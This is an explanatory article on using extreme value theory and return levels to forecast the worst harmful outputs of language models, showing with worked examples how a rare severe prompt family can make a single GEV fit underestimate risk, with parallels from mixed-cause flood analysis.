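# Return levels for the worst harmful outputs of language models, and whether mixed prompts break a single extreme value fit

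## Return levels and the theorem behind them

A return level describes how bad the worst of many events is likely to be. Engineers use return levels for floods. The hundred-year flood at a given place is the water level that the highest flood of any one year has a one in a hundred chance of exceeding. The same calculation works for a language model once someone gives each of its outputs a severity score, which is higher for more harmful outputs. Batches of outputs take the place of years, so the return level is the severity that the worst output of a batch exceeds, on average, once in a stated number of batches. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, provides a way to extrapolate return levels from far fewer batches than that.

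Developers have reason to extrapolate because their tests are small compared with deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which only one in every hundred million prompts is likely to get a chat model to do something it should refuse. A test on a million prompts will most likely miss every such prompt, but ten billion prompts in deployment will include about a hundred of them. Larger tests help only up to a point. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and set out to detect new misbehaviors only down to an incidence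 of about 0.003%. A behavior just below that rate would still occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion responses.

The standard method fits one extreme value distribution to the outputs from all prompts. But users send models very different kinds of prompts, and a rare kind may produce far worse outputs than the rest. Whether a single fit still works in that case depends on the theory's assumptions.

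### Block maxima and the GEV distribution

The analysis divides a long series of scored outputs into blocks of equal size, say 1,000 outputs each, and keeps only the highest severity score in each block, called the block maximum. *Analysis and Simulation of Extremes and Rare Events in Complex Systems* (Carney, Kantz and Nicol, 2020) describes the weather version, in which a block is 365 daily rainfall totals and each year yields one maximum.

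To the maxima statisticians fit the generalized extreme value distribution, or GEV distribution. It gives the probability that a block maximum is at most z as

G(z) = exp( −(1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ) ),

for every z at which 1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ is positive. The location μ sets where the maxima lie and the scale σ, always positive, sets how widely they spread. The shape parameter ξ controls what happens far out in the tail. As ξ approaches 0 the formula turns into

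G(z) = exp( −exp(−(z − μ)/σ) ),

which is the Gumbel distribution.

When ξ is positive (the Fréchet type), the tail is heavy. The probability of exceeding a high severity z falls off like z^(−1/ξ), and the next record can be far larger than the last. When ξ is zero (the Gumbel type), the tail also has no upper limit, but it thins out exponentially. When ξ is negative (the Weibull type), the fitted distribution has an upper limit of μ − σ/ξ and gives zero probability to anything above it. According to *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (Belzile and Davison, 2020), fitted shapes rarely fall below −0.3 in practice and are very often close to zero. This makes the type hard to determine, because a small error in ξ near zero can change it.

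### A theorem about limits

This family is chosen because of the extremal types theorem, which goes back to Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett in 1928 and Boris Gnedenko in 1943. Let M be the largest of k independent draws from one distribution. M tends to increase with k, so the theorem concerns a rescaled maximum, (M − b)/a, where the constants b and a > 0 may change with k. If some choice of constants makes the distribution of the rescaled maximum converge to a non-degenerate limit (one not concentrated on a single point) as k grows, that limit is a GEV distribution. Bücher and Zhou (2018), in *A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak-over-threshold approach*, stress that no other non-degenerate limit exists. Carney and colleagues compare the GEV distribution's role to that of the normal distribution.

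For example, if scores have an exponential tail, so that a score exceeds x with probability e^(−x), then all k scores in a block stay below x with probability (1 − e^(−x))^k. Substituting x = log k + y gives (1 − e^(−y)/k)^k, which tends to exp(−e^(−y)) as k grows. This limit is the Gumbel distribution with location 0 and scale 1, and the rescaling constants are b = log k and a = 1.

Each of the conditions can fail for a language model. Replies within one long conversation are not independent, although Carney and colleagues point to results that extend the theorem to weakly dependent series. If the scale has a top grade that the model occasionally reaches, the limit is degenerate, because in large enough blocks every maximum equals that grade. A prompt family is a group of prompts whose outputs share one severity distribution. A fixed random mix of families still counts as one distribution,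 but the blocks may have to be enormous before the limit becomes a good approximation.

The theorem describes only the limit as blocks grow without end, so it gives no guarantee for blocks of 1,000 outputs or any other particular size. Users of the method assume that the limit holds exactly at their chosen block size. *A Bayesian block maxima over threshold approach applied to corrosion assessment* (2025), a study of pitting in heat exchanger tubes, acknowledges that nobody can be sure the blocks are large enough.

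The speed at which maxima approach the GEV limit varies greatly with the distribution of scores, and Bücher and Zhou tabulate it for common distributions. For exponential scores, the error in the GEV approximation shrinks in inverse proportion to the block size. For normal scores, it shrinks more slowly than any power of the block size. Belzile and Davison give a formula for the shape that best describes the maxima at a finite block size. For normal scores, this shape is about −0.08 with blocks of 1,000 and about −0.04 with blocks of a million, although the limiting shape is 0. A negative shape implies an upper limit on scores, so an analyst who fits these maxima will tend to find a ceiling that does not exist and include it in the extrapolation. Belzile and Davison conclude that extrapolations far beyond the data are inevitably biased for this reason.

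Larger blocks reduce the bias, but they leave fewer maxima, which makes the fit noisier. *Generalized random forest for extreme quantile regression* (2025) describes this trade-off in general terms. A million outputs make 1,000 blocks of 1,000 but only 100 blocks of 10,000. Hydrologists can use the year as their block, but model outputs have no such natural unit. *Multi-objective Bayesian optimization for blocking in extreme value analysis* (Irfan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes automatic selection of the block size as an open challenge. In its manufacturing case, the block size that predicted best during training did worse than others on unseen data. The fitted parameters also depend on the block size. In the exponential example the location is log k, so a quoted location can't be interpreted without its block size.

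### Exceedances of a threshold

Keeping one score per block wastes data, since the second-worst output of a bad block may be worse than the maximum of a quiet one. The alternative is to fix a high threshold u and keep every score above it. For a wide class of distributions the amounts by which scores exceed u follow, as u rises, a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(score > u + y, given score > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/τ)^(−1/ξ),

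or exp(−y/τ) when ξ = 0. The shape ξ is the same as in the GEV distribution of the block maxima. The scale τ equals σ + ξ(u − μ), so the two descriptions of the tail agree. To turn the conditional probability into a plain one, multiply by the fraction of scores that lie above u. Wang and Sato (2023), in *Understanding Parameter Saliency via Extreme Value Theory*, used this recipe inside an image classifier, to rank the filters most likely to have caused a given misclassification.

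Choosing the threshold involves the same trade-off as choosing the block size. It must be high enough to exclude ordinary scores that have nothing to do with the tail, but low enough to leave enough scores to fit. Many statisticians consider the threshold method more efficient than block maxima, but Bücher and Zhou dispute this. Which method converges faster depends on the distribution of the data, and when the rates are equal, block maxima typically give estimates with a smaller variance but a larger bias. When extremes cluster, Bücher and Zhou recommend block maxima for return levels and threshold methods for quantiles of single observations.

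### From the fit to a return level

Let m be the return period, counted in blocks. The return level z is the severity that a block maximum exceeds with probability 1/m, which means that G(z) = 1 − 1/m. Taking logarithms of both sides and changing the sign gives

(1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ) = −log(1 − 1/m).

Raising both sides to the power −ξ and solving for z gives the return level:

z = μ + (σ/ξ) × ( (−log(1 − 1/m))^(−ξ) − 1 ).

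At ξ = 0 the same steps give z = μ − σ log(−log(1 − 1/m)), which is approximately μ + σ log m for large m. A Gumbel return level therefore rises by about 2.3σ with every tenfold increase in the number of blocks.

The worst output in m blocks is more likely than not to exceed the m-block return level, whatever the underlying distribution, so the level is not an upper bound for that period, though the phrase "once in m blocks" can suggest otherwise. If the blocks are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds the level is 1 − (1 − 1/m)^m, which for large m is close to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Belzile and Davison give the probability of no exceedance as about 37%, of exactly one as also 37%, of two as 18% and of three as 6%. *Design-Life Levels for Environmental Extremes* (2025) cites critics who hold that talk of return periods can obscure the actual risk of failure. It favors fixing a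 planning horizon and finding the level that the maximum over the whole horizon will stay below with a chosen probability.

For example, suppose severity has an exponential tail with scale 1 and each block holds 1,000 outputs. The block maxima then approximately follow a Gumbel distribution with location log 1,000 = 6.9 and scale 1. The return level for a million blocks, or a billion outputs, is 6.9 + 13.8, or about 20.7. A direct calculation gives the same level, since the probability that a single output exceeds 20.7 is e^(−20.7), or about one in a billion.

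The actual worst output among the billion is random. The maximum of many independent GEV variables also has a GEV distribution with the same shape, and here it is Gumbel with location 20.7 and scale 1. The maximum has a median of 21.1 and a 90% chance of falling between 19.6 and 23.7. A developer who wants only a 1% chance that any of the billion outputs exceeds a given level would need to set that level at about 25.3.

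Everything so far assumes that the shape ξ is exactly 0. The return levels below use different values of ξ, with the location still at 6.9 and the scale at 1.

| Blocks of 1,000 outputs | ξ = −0.1 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.6 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| 1,000 | 11.9 | 13.8 | 16.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 20.7 | 36.7 |

At 100 blocks the three curves differ by about two units, and a tester with 100 maxima would struggle to tell them apart. At a million blocks the highest is more than twice the lowest. A severity of 20.7 occurs once in a million blocks at ξ = 0, about once in 5,900 blocks at ξ = 0.1, and never at ξ = −0.1, because the fitted ceiling there is 16.9.

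Errors of this kind have occurred in practice. In December 1999, about 911 mm of rain fell over three days on the Venezuelan coastal state of Vargas, and the landslides that followed killed an estimated 30,000 people. Belzile and Davison recount that a fit to the annual maxima up to 1998 had implied a return period of roughly 18 million years for such an event, while more sophisticated models gave much more reasonable figures. For their own analysis, they fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the 142 daily totals above 27 mm and estimated the median of the fifty-year maximum at 148 mm, with a 95% interval from 109 to 247 mm. The interval extends much further above the median than below it, so a symmetric margin of error would understate the danger.

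### An early use on machine learning

Return levels were used in machine learning before anyone applied them to harmful text. In *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory*, Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan (2024) used them to estimate the worst-case time that a training run, or a neural network controlling a physical system, might take to reach its goal. They measured running time instead of severity. They call their fits GEV fits, but they fitted exceedances of a threshold, arguing that block maxima suit seasonal data better.

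Their introductory example estimates a shape of 0.0, with a standard error of 0.1, from 4,419 response times of a server that applies filters to photographs. In the exponential example above, lowering the shape by one standard error gives a return level of 14.4 at a billion outputs, and raising it by one gives 36.7. More data narrows this range slowly, because the variance of such estimates is inversely proportional to the number of extremes in the fit. A standard error of 0.01 would take about a hundred times as many extremes.

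They then tested predictions against later measurements. On ten training tasks for a simple classifier, each at three horizons of up to 10,000 queries, the predicted return level fell below the longest time observed in 22 of 30 cases. That is only about three more than a perfect fit would produce, since the observed maximum exceeds even a correct return level about 63% of the time. The prediction still beat the baseline, which took the longest time seen so far as the worst case, in 25 of the 30 cases. The horizons overlap, so the 30 cases are not independent tests.

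The 95% interval around the return level contained the observed maximum in 57% of predictions for four other training algorithms and in 75% for three neural network controllers. Some intervals succeeded largely because they were wide. For logistic regression, a standard classifier, the interval missed the observed maximum at every horizon up to 5,000 queries. At 10,000 queries it contained the observed maximum of 26.8 seconds, but it ran from 10.6 to 30.2 seconds around an estimate of 20.4. The intervals also account only for uncertainty about the return level, not for how much the next maximum varies around it, so there is no reason to expect them to contain that maximum 95% of the time.

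### Worst output, riskiest prompt, any failure

There is little doubt about what is being forecast for running times, but for language models there are at least three possibilities. Studies that use similar mathematics may therefore be forecasting different things.

A return level estimates how severe the worst of, say, a billion answers may be, so it needs graded scores. A related method fixes a severity and estimates the probability of reaching it. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, do this for runaway length and degenerate repetition, which use extra computing power but need not harm anyone. They compute the probability under a prompt distribution they constructed, and they warn against reading it as an estimate of how often the behavior occurs in deployment. The same warning applies to return levels, because a different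 mix of prompts has a different tail.

Jones and colleagues instead forecast "worst-query risk", the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. A prompt's elicitation probability is the probability that one sampled response to it shows the harmful behavior. Each response either shows the behavior or does not, so only the probability of producing it varies by degree. To forecast the maximum, they fit a straight line to the Gumbel tail of transformed elicitation probabilities and use it to estimate the value that one prompt in n reaches. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that this value, much like a return level, is a fixed quantity near the random maximum.

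The third candidate is the chance of any failure at all. If the model answers each of n prompts once, and prompt i has elicitation probability p(i), the chance of at least one harmful response is

1 − (1 − p(1)) × (1 − p(2)) × … × (1 − p(n)).

Jones and colleagues call the chance of at least one harmful output the aggregate risk. It approximately equals the expected number of harmful outputs only when that number is small. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) equates the two for a million queries a day, each with a one in a million probability of a harmful output. The expected number is then one a day, but the chance of at least one is about 63%, by the same arithmetic as for return levels.

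These quantities can move in opposite directions. In the example of the million queries, no prompt has an elicitation probability above 0.000001, but the chance of at least one harmful output on a given day is 63%. If one prompt instead elicited a harmful output half the time and the other 999,999 never did, the highest elicitation probability would be half a million times greater, but the chance of any harmful output would fall to 50%. Both figures would be the same whether the harmful output was a crude insult or a working recipe for a nerve agent, so a severity score is needed to distinguish these cases.

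## A worked case: one severe prompt family hidden among ordinary prompts

In the exponential example above, all outputs had the same score distribution. Suppose instead that the prompts come from two families. Family A holds the ordinary prompts, whose outputs exceed a score s with probability e^(−s), as before. Family B makes up one prompt in 10,000, and its outputs exceed s with probability e^(−s/3). Scores average 1 in family A and 3 in family B, so a typical output from B is not alarming. The families differ mainly in their tails, where an output from A has about two chances in a billion of scoring above 20 and an output from B has more than one chance in a thousand.

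A random output from the mixed traffic exceeds s with probability

0.9999 × e^(−s) + 0.0001 × e^(−s/3),

where the first term belongs to A and the second to B. Ignoring the factor 0.9999, the terms are equal when e^(2s/3) = 10,000, which gives s = 1.5 × log 10,000 = 13.8. Each family then contributes a probability of one in a million. Among outputs that score above 10, those from A outnumber those from B by about 13 to 1. Above 20, outputs from B outnumber those from A by about 62 to 1.

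### What a test of 200,000 outputs contains

A tester collects 200 blocks of 1,000 outputs, drawing every prompt at random from this traffic. About 20 of the 200,000 outputs come from B. The level that one of a family's outputs exceeds on average is log 200,000 = 12.2 for A and 3 log 20 = 9.0 for B. The worst output from B therefore usually scores lower than the worst from A, and the highest scores show no sign of a second family.

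Cao and Zhang (2020), in *New extreme value theory for maxima of maxima*, prove the rule that allows such comparisons. If the expected numbers of exceedances in the two families add up to t, the chance that no output exceeds its family's level approaches e^(−t) as both families grow. The level for the whole test is the score at which the two expected numbers add up to 1.

Because the actual maxima vary around these levels, the highest score of the whole test comes from B about 26% of the time. Even then, the score is seldom a clear outlier. At least one output from B scores above 15 in about 13% of tests, and at least one from A does in about 6%, so a tester could not infer much from a score of 16.

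Taking block maxima removes most of the remaining evidence of B. About 19 of the 200 blocks contain a prompt from B, but the maximum in those blocks usually still comes from A, so on average fewer than two of the 200 maxima come from B. A fit that recovered A's distribution exactly would put the return level for a million blocks, or a billion outputs, at 20.7. The true level is about 34.5, because a billion outputs include 100,000 from B and 3 log 100,000 = 34.5.

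In the table below, each level is the score that one output in the batch exceeds on average.

| Outputs | Expected from B | Level for A alone | Level for B alone | Level for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 20 | 12.2 | 9.0 | 12.6 |
| 1 million | 100 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 15.0 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 16.1 | 20.7 | 20.8 |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | 20.7 | 34.5 | 34.5 |

Of a billion outputs, about 101 would exceed 20.7, one from A and 100 from B. A developer who relied on that figure would expect only one. The return period of that level is about 9,900 blocks instead of a million. The worst of the billion outputs has a median of 35.6 and a 90% chance of falling between 31.2 and 43.4. With B in the traffic, about 22 outputs exceed 25.3, whereas with A alone there was a 1% chance that even one would.

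An analyst who estimates the shape ξ instead of setting it to zero may well report an interval that reaches 34.5, since even a shape of 0.1 gives 36.7. But the interval would be nearly as wide if B did not exist.

The size of the error depends on how rare and how severe the hidden family is. If B has share w and scale c, with c above 1, the two families contribute equally at a crossover score of log(1/w) × c/(c − 1), where each contributes probability w^(c/(c−1)). With a scale of 2 instead of 3, the crossover rises to 18.4, which each family exceeds once in 100 million outputs. Such a family is harder to find, but it causes a smaller error, because it raises the billion-output level only from 20.7 to 23.2. Keeping the scale at 3 and making B one prompt in a million has a similar effect. Each family then exceeds the crossover once in a billion outputs, and the billion-output level is 21.9.

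### Three ways to fill a block

So far the tester has drawn each prompt at random from the traffic. Other ways of sampling give block maxima a different distribution, even when the families and their proportions stay the same. Let F_j(z) be the probability that an output from family j scores at most z, let w_j be the share of that family, and let n be the number of outputs per block.

When prompts arrive at random, a single output stays at or below z with probability Σ w_j F_j(z), where the sum runs over the families. All n outputs are independent, so the block maximum stays at or below z with probability

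[ Σ w_j F_j(z) ]^n.

A benchmark usually contains a fixed number of prompts from each category. With n_j prompts from family j in every block, the probability is a product over the families:

F_1(z)^(n_1) × F_2(z)^(n_2) × …

A tester may also work through one category at a time, or an automated job may send thousands of similar prompts in a row. Each block then comes entirely from one family, which is family j with probability w_j, and the maximum stays at or below z with probability

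Σ w_j F_j(z)^n.

If the quotas match the traffic, random prompts and fixed quotas give nearly the same return levels for long return periods, because the expected number of exceedances per block is the same. They differ at lower levels because quotas remove the random variation in the number of prompts from each family. With blocks of 10,000 prompts, random sampling leaves 37% of blocks with no prompt from B, while a quota puts exactly one in each block.

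Quotas that do not match the traffic cause a more serious problem. Suppose the tester fills each block of 1,000 with 500 prompts from each family. B now supplies most of the maxima, so its tail can be estimated from the fit, but the return level for a million such blocks is 3 log 500,000,000, or about 60, compared with 34.5 for the real traffic. The estimate is correct for the tested mix, but to apply it to deployment, the developer has to know B's share of real traffic. An error of a factor of ten in that share changes the return level by 6.9.

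The product formula holds for any independent outputs, even if each has its own distribution. In *Global Fluctuations in Physical Systems*, a review of sums and extremes in physics, Clusel and Bertin (2008) call it "essentially useless for practical purposes" because the individual distributions are generally unknown. The formula is more useful with a few large prompt families, because a tester can sample each family separately, but this only helps with families the tester has thought of.

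### When two families keep pace

For fixed quotas, Cao and Zhang derive the limiting distribution of the overall maximum as the blocks grow. They rescale each family's maximum separately and compare the rescaling constants. If one family's maximum outgrows the other's, the limit depends only on that family. If the two maxima remain comparable, the limit is a product of two extreme value distributions, which is sometimes not a GEV distribution.

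In the exponential example, the families keep pace if the number of outputs from B grows like the cube root of the number from A. Write n_B = c × n_A^(1/3) with c constant. The probability that the maximum is at most log n_A + x then tends to

exp( −e^(−x) − c × e^(−x/3) ).

Both factors are Gumbel distributions, but their scales are 1 and 3, and Cao and Zhang note that such a product is a single Gumbel distribution only if the scales are equal. The constant c also measures how strongly B affects the maximum at a given sample size. It is 0.34 in the test of 200,000 outputs, 1 at a million and 100 at a billion. Under real traffic, B's count grows in proportion to A's, much faster than the cube root of A's count, so c keeps rising and B eventually dominates the maximum.

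Cao and Zhang also simulated cases in which neither family dominated the maxima. In one, they mixed 100 draws from a normal distribution with 200 draws from a uniform distribution between −2 and 2, kept the largest, and repeated this 10,000 times. The histogram of the maxima had two peaks, which no GEV distribution has. Another simulation combined a heavy-tailed family with a bounded one. Its histogram resembled that of a bounded score even though the true distribution had no upper limit. They warn that the more plentiful data on the left can make a GEV fit underestimate the long right tail. The test with families A and B is even harder for the analyst because B supplies too few maxima to form a visible second peak.

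*Extreme Limit Theory of Competing Risks under Power Normalization* (2023) extends this work to maxima rescaled by a power instead of a shift and a stretch. Its limit distributions also include versions with the left part cut off.

### The heaviest tail governs in the limit

With prompts drawn at random, the extremal types theorem still applies, since a fixed mix of families counts as one distribution. To see what the limit is, take a block of k outputs and consider the level z = 3 log(k/10,000) + 3y. The expected number of outputs above it is e^(−y) from B and

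(10^12 / k²) × e^(−3y)

from A. As k grows, A's contribution vanishes, and the maximum approaches a Gumbel distribution with B's scale of 3. A's share of 99.99% has no influence on the scale or the shape of the limit.

The same happens with heavier tails. *Extreme value analysis for mixture models with heavy-tailed impurity* (Panov and Morozova, 2021) studies a mixture of ordinary scores, whose tail falls off like an exponential of some power of the score, and scores whose tail falls off like x^(−α). If the heavy-tailed family's share is fixed, the limit is a Fréchet distribution with shape 1/α. A smaller fixed share changes the limit's scale but not its shape.

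All of this applies only to very large blocks. At k = 1,000, the factor 10^12/k² is a million, so A dominates B at the level where B's own limit would apply. The factor falls to 1 at a million outputs per block and to 0.01 at ten million. Collecting 200 blocks of ten million would take two billion outputs, twice as many as the deployment the test is meant to forecast. With blocks of 1,000, the maxima closely follow A's Gumbel distribution, and the fit would probably pass the usual checks.

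Somewhat larger tests can lead to the opposite error. The true return level, plotted against the logarithm of the return period, rises with slope 1 at first, steepens around the crossover and then continues as a straight line with slope 3. The return level curve of a GEV distribution with positive shape also bends upward, but it keeps getting steeper. An analyst whose data reach just past the crossover may therefore mistake the bend for a heavy tail and extrapolate too high.

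The rule that the heaviest tail governs applies only when there is a heaviest tail. Among finitely many prompt families with exponential scores there always is one, and the limiting shape stays at zero, but among infinitely many there may not be. *Asymptotic tail behavior of phase-type scale mixture distributions* (2015) covers a broad class that includes mixtures of exponential scores with different scales, and shows that such a mixture is heavy-tailed exactly when the scales have no upper bound. "Heavy-tailed" here means that the tail thins out more slowly than every exponential, which can happen even without a positive shape parameter.

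For example, suppose the outputs of each family exceed s with probability e^(−rs), and the rate r varies across prompts according to a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance 1/4. Averaging over the families gives a probability of (1 + s/4)^(−4), which is exactly a generalized Pareto distribution with shape 0.25. One output in a billion then exceeds a score of about 707, compared with 20.7 when every prompt has rate 1. The mixture has a heavy tail, although no single family does, because a few very rare families have extremely large scales 1/r. It is hard to say whether real prompts resemble two families or a continuous range of them, and a test of moderate size may not be enough to distinguish the two.

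### One family per block

When each block comes from a single family, its outputs are no longer independent draws from the mixture, because the first output is informative about the rest. The theorem still applies within each family. With blocks of 1,000, the maxima approximately follow a Gumbel distribution with location 6.9 and scale 1 for A, and location 20.7 and scale 3 for B. The maxima of all blocks follow a mixture of these two distributions, which a single GEV distribution generally can't represent. If half of the blocks came from B, a histogram of the maxima would have two well-separated peaks.

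At a share of one in 10,000, the chance that 200 blocks include one from B is 2%. In the other 98% of tests, all the maxima come from A, so the tester sees only one of the peaks, and no analysis of the maxima could reveal B. Random prompts at least put about 20 of B's outputs into the data, where someone reading the responses might notice them.

The mixture's return levels are 13.9 at 1,000 blocks, 16.1 at 5,000, 21.9 at 20,000 and 34.5 at a million. Between 5,000 and 20,000 blocks the level rises by 5.7, more than it would for A alone (1.4) or B alone (4.2). The curve steepens where the blocks from B begin to affect the return level, then flattens again. A GEV distribution's return level curve is either straight or bends in one direction throughout, so no choice of its three parameters can match this shape.

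Using larger blocks does not fix the GEV fit. As n grows, the ratio of a block's largest score to log n approaches 1 for blocks from A and 3 for blocks from B. The distribution of this ratio therefore converges to one that takes the value 1 with probability 0.9999 and the value 3 with probability 0.0001. This limit is non-degenerate but not a GEV distribution, which is possible because the outputs in a block are not independent.

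### Repeated samples of one prompt

Language models usually give different answers when asked the same question again, so testers often sample each prompt many times. The outputs are then independent only given the prompt. If a block contains n/r prompts with r samples each, and all outputs in a family share one distribution, the maximum stays at or below z with probability

[ Σ w_j F_j(z)^r ]^(n/r).

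Setting r = 1 gives the formula for random prompts, and r = n gives the formula for one family per block. For a fixed r, the theorem applies again as the number of prompts grows, but the number of independent draws equals the number of prompts, not the number of outputs.

With a fixed budget of 200,000 outputs, sampling each prompt more than once makes a test more likely to miss B. A test with 200,000 different prompts is practically certain to include some from B. The chance of missing B altogether is about 14% with 20,000 prompts sampled ten times each, and rises to 82% with 2,000 prompts sampled a hundred times each.

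The theorem's extension to weakly dependent series does not cover a block of samples from one prompt. It requires dependence to fade as outputs lie further apart, but the thousandth output depends on the shared prompt as much as the second does. *Limiting Behavior of Maxima under Dependence* (2024) proves that, for one class of sequences with a hidden common cause, the usual condition of fading dependence holds only if the outputs are fully independent.

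Simeon Berman derived a different limit for such sequences in 1962. Suppose prompts differ only by a factor W, so that the tail probability for a given prompt is W times a common tail. Let H be the limit that the common tail alone would produce, and let v(x) = −log H(x). Given the prompt, the rescaled maximum stays at or below x with probability close to e^(−W v(x)). Averaging over W gives the limit E[e^(−W v(x))]. A prompt that is twice as prone to severe outputs therefore behaves like an ordinary prompt sampled twice as often. Families A and B do not fit this pattern, because the ratio of their tail probabilities, e^(2s/3), grows without bound instead of staying constant.

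### Unequal numbers of outputs

The same formula appears when users differ in how many outputs they receive. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (Buhai, 2026) studies the best wage offer a worker finds when some workers receive more offers than others, and the same mathematics applies to the worst output a user sees. Each user has an activity level X, which averages 1 across users, and receives a Poisson number of outputs with mean θX. As θ grows, the distribution function of the rescaled maximum for a randomly chosen user converges to E[e^(−X v(x))].

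If activity levels and scores both follow exponential distributions, the limit is the logistic distribution, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is outside the GEV family. When users receive 1,000 outputs on average, the median user's worst score is 7.3 if they all receive about the same number, and 6.9 if activity is exponentially distributed. But the score that one user in a thousand exceeds is 13.8 in both cases.

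Buhai proves both effects in general. When users are unequally active, a random user's worst output is never more likely to exceed a given level than when they are equally active. Far out in the tail, this difference disappears and the shape parameter stays the same, because the chance of a very rare output depends almost entirely on the average number of draws. A single GEV distribution fitted to users' maxima would therefore be wrong in the middle but could still be right in the tail.

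This result assumes that every user's outputs come from the same severity distribution, which is false if active users also send more dangerous prompts. It also describes a randomly chosen user, not the worst case among all users. *Extreme Behavior of Competing Risks with Random Sample Size* (2024) studies the maximum across competing families when the number of draws is random, and derives limits both when that number is independent of the scores and when it is not.

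### Families that become rarer as the sample grows

So far B's share has stayed fixed, but it could fall, for instance if a developer keeps patching the worst prompts while traffic grows. Panov and Morozova study this case, and their results also suit a large but finite sample in which a severe family is barely present. In a simple version of their model, ordinary scores exceed x with probability e^(−x) and severe ones with probability x^(−α). If there are k outputs and the severe family's share is ε, we expect kε severe outputs.

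The largest ordinary score is then close to log k, and the largest severe score is of order (kε)^(1/α). If kε grows more slowly than (log k)^α, the ordinary family produces the largest score overall and the limit is Gumbel. If it grows faster, the severe family does and the limit is Fréchet. Because log k grows so slowly, very few severe outputs are needed to produce the largest score. With α = 1.5, a million ordinary outputs have a typical maximum of 13.8, and about 51 severe outputs are enough to match it.

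At the boundary, where kε = c × (log k)^α for some constant c, the ordinary maximum varies so little relative to its size that it converges to a constant after rescaling, while the severe maximum remains random. In the limit, the larger of the two equals that constant with probability e^(−c) and otherwise follows the upper part of a Fréchet distribution. The limiting distribution therefore has a jump at the constant, so it is not a GEV distribution.

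Panov and Morozova then put a ceiling on the severe scores and let it rise with the sample size. Depending on how fast the ceiling rises and the severe share falls, the maximum can have any of six limits, or no rescaling gives a non-degenerate limit. They simulated four combinations, each with 1,000 samples of 1,000 draws and α = 1.5. When the ceiling rose fast enough not to matter, the maxima were consistent with a Gumbel distribution at a severe share of about 0.7% and with a Fréchet distribution at about 4.8%. With the larger share and a low ceiling, they were again consistent with a Gumbel distribution.

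They also applied the model to 1,130 positive hourly returns on BMW shares in 2019 and attributed 5.1% of them to the heavy-tailed component. They assign the highest returns to that component and choose the share at which the remaining returns best fit the ordinary distribution. This procedure would not find family B in the test of 200,000 outputs, because B's scores average 3 and about 10,000 outputs from A score above 3. Removing the highest scores would mostly remove outputs from A.

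### Outputs that all differ

If every output can have its own distribution, almost nothing remains of the theorem. Clusel and Bertin show this with an example adapted from Michael Falk and colleagues. Start with any distribution F(z), and let output i stay at or below z with probability F(z)^(g_i), where g_i is a positive number. By the product formula, the maximum of N outputs stays at or below z with probability

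F(z)^(g_1 + g_2 + … + g_N).

Output i thus counts as g_i draws from F. If g_i = 1/2^i, the exponents sum to 1 in the limit, and the maximum of infinitely many outputs has distribution F. Since F was arbitrary, the limit can be any distribution. If a model's outputs became safer this quickly, its worst output would come from the first few, and further testing would add almost nothing.

If the sum of the exponents grows without bound, the limiting distribution of the maximum is again one of the three standard types, under the same conditions on F as for identically distributed outputs. But the sum can grow very slowly. With g_i = 1/i, the maximum of a million outputs is distributed like the maximum of about 14 draws from F, and the maximum of a billion like that of about 21.

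## Flood records that mix several causes

River engineers faced the problem of mixed families long before anyone scored the outputs of a language model. They use years as blocks, so each block maximum is the year's highest flow at a gauge, which may come from a rainstorm one year and melting snow the next. The US federal guidelines, Bulletin 17C, generally assume that similar processes produce the largest flood every year, as the US Geological Survey (USGS) explains in *Interagency Flood-Typing and Mixed Population Studies* (2026). The USGS is now evaluating methods for mixed causes, with the goal of national guidance.

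### Rain, cyclones, snow and ice

Each cause produces floods at its own rate and with its own range of sizes. Ordinary rainstorms may raise a river several times a year, mostly by modest amounts. Tropical cyclones reach many rivers only once every few years or decades, but one can bring far more rain than an ordinary storm. Snow melts every spring in cold regions, and the amount on the ground limits the size of the flood unless heavy rain falls at the same time.

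Ice jams cause floods in yet another way. Christensen and Hayes (2023), in *Flow Frequency Mixed-Population Analysis*, describe how they form on the Yellowstone River, which flows north past Glendive, Montana. The headwaters thaw while ice still covers the colder reaches downstream. The rising water lifts and breaks that ice, and the pieces catch on bends, islands and bridges. Water backs up behind the jam and rushes out when the jam gives way.

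The annual maximum is the largest flow that any of these causes produces in the year. If the causes act independently, the probability that the maximum stays below a given flow is the product of the probabilities that each cause's largest flow stays below it, as with fixed quotas of prompts.

Identifying the cause of each flood takes a lot of work. *Benchmark dataset of historical annual peak floods classified by causal mechanisms* (Hamshaw, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts classified 1,763 annual maxima from 18 gauges by hand, using several lines of evidence for each flood. They attributed 49% to rain, 28% to snowmelt and 22% to both, and could not assign the remaining 1%.

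### The dog-leg

Hydrologists usually check a fit by eye. They sort the n annual maxima from lowest to highest, give the i-th one the probability p = i/(n + 1), and plot its flow against −log(−log p). In a Gumbel distribution, the flow for probability p is μ − σ log(−log p), so maxima from a single Gumbel distribution lie near a straight line with slope σ.

When plotted, flood maxima from two causes often follow a gentle line up to some flow and a steeper line beyond it. Hydrologists call this bend the dog-leg. The lower slope reflects the scale of the ordinary floods, and the upper slope reflects the scale of the rare ones. The bend lies near the flow that floods from either cause are equally likely to exceed.

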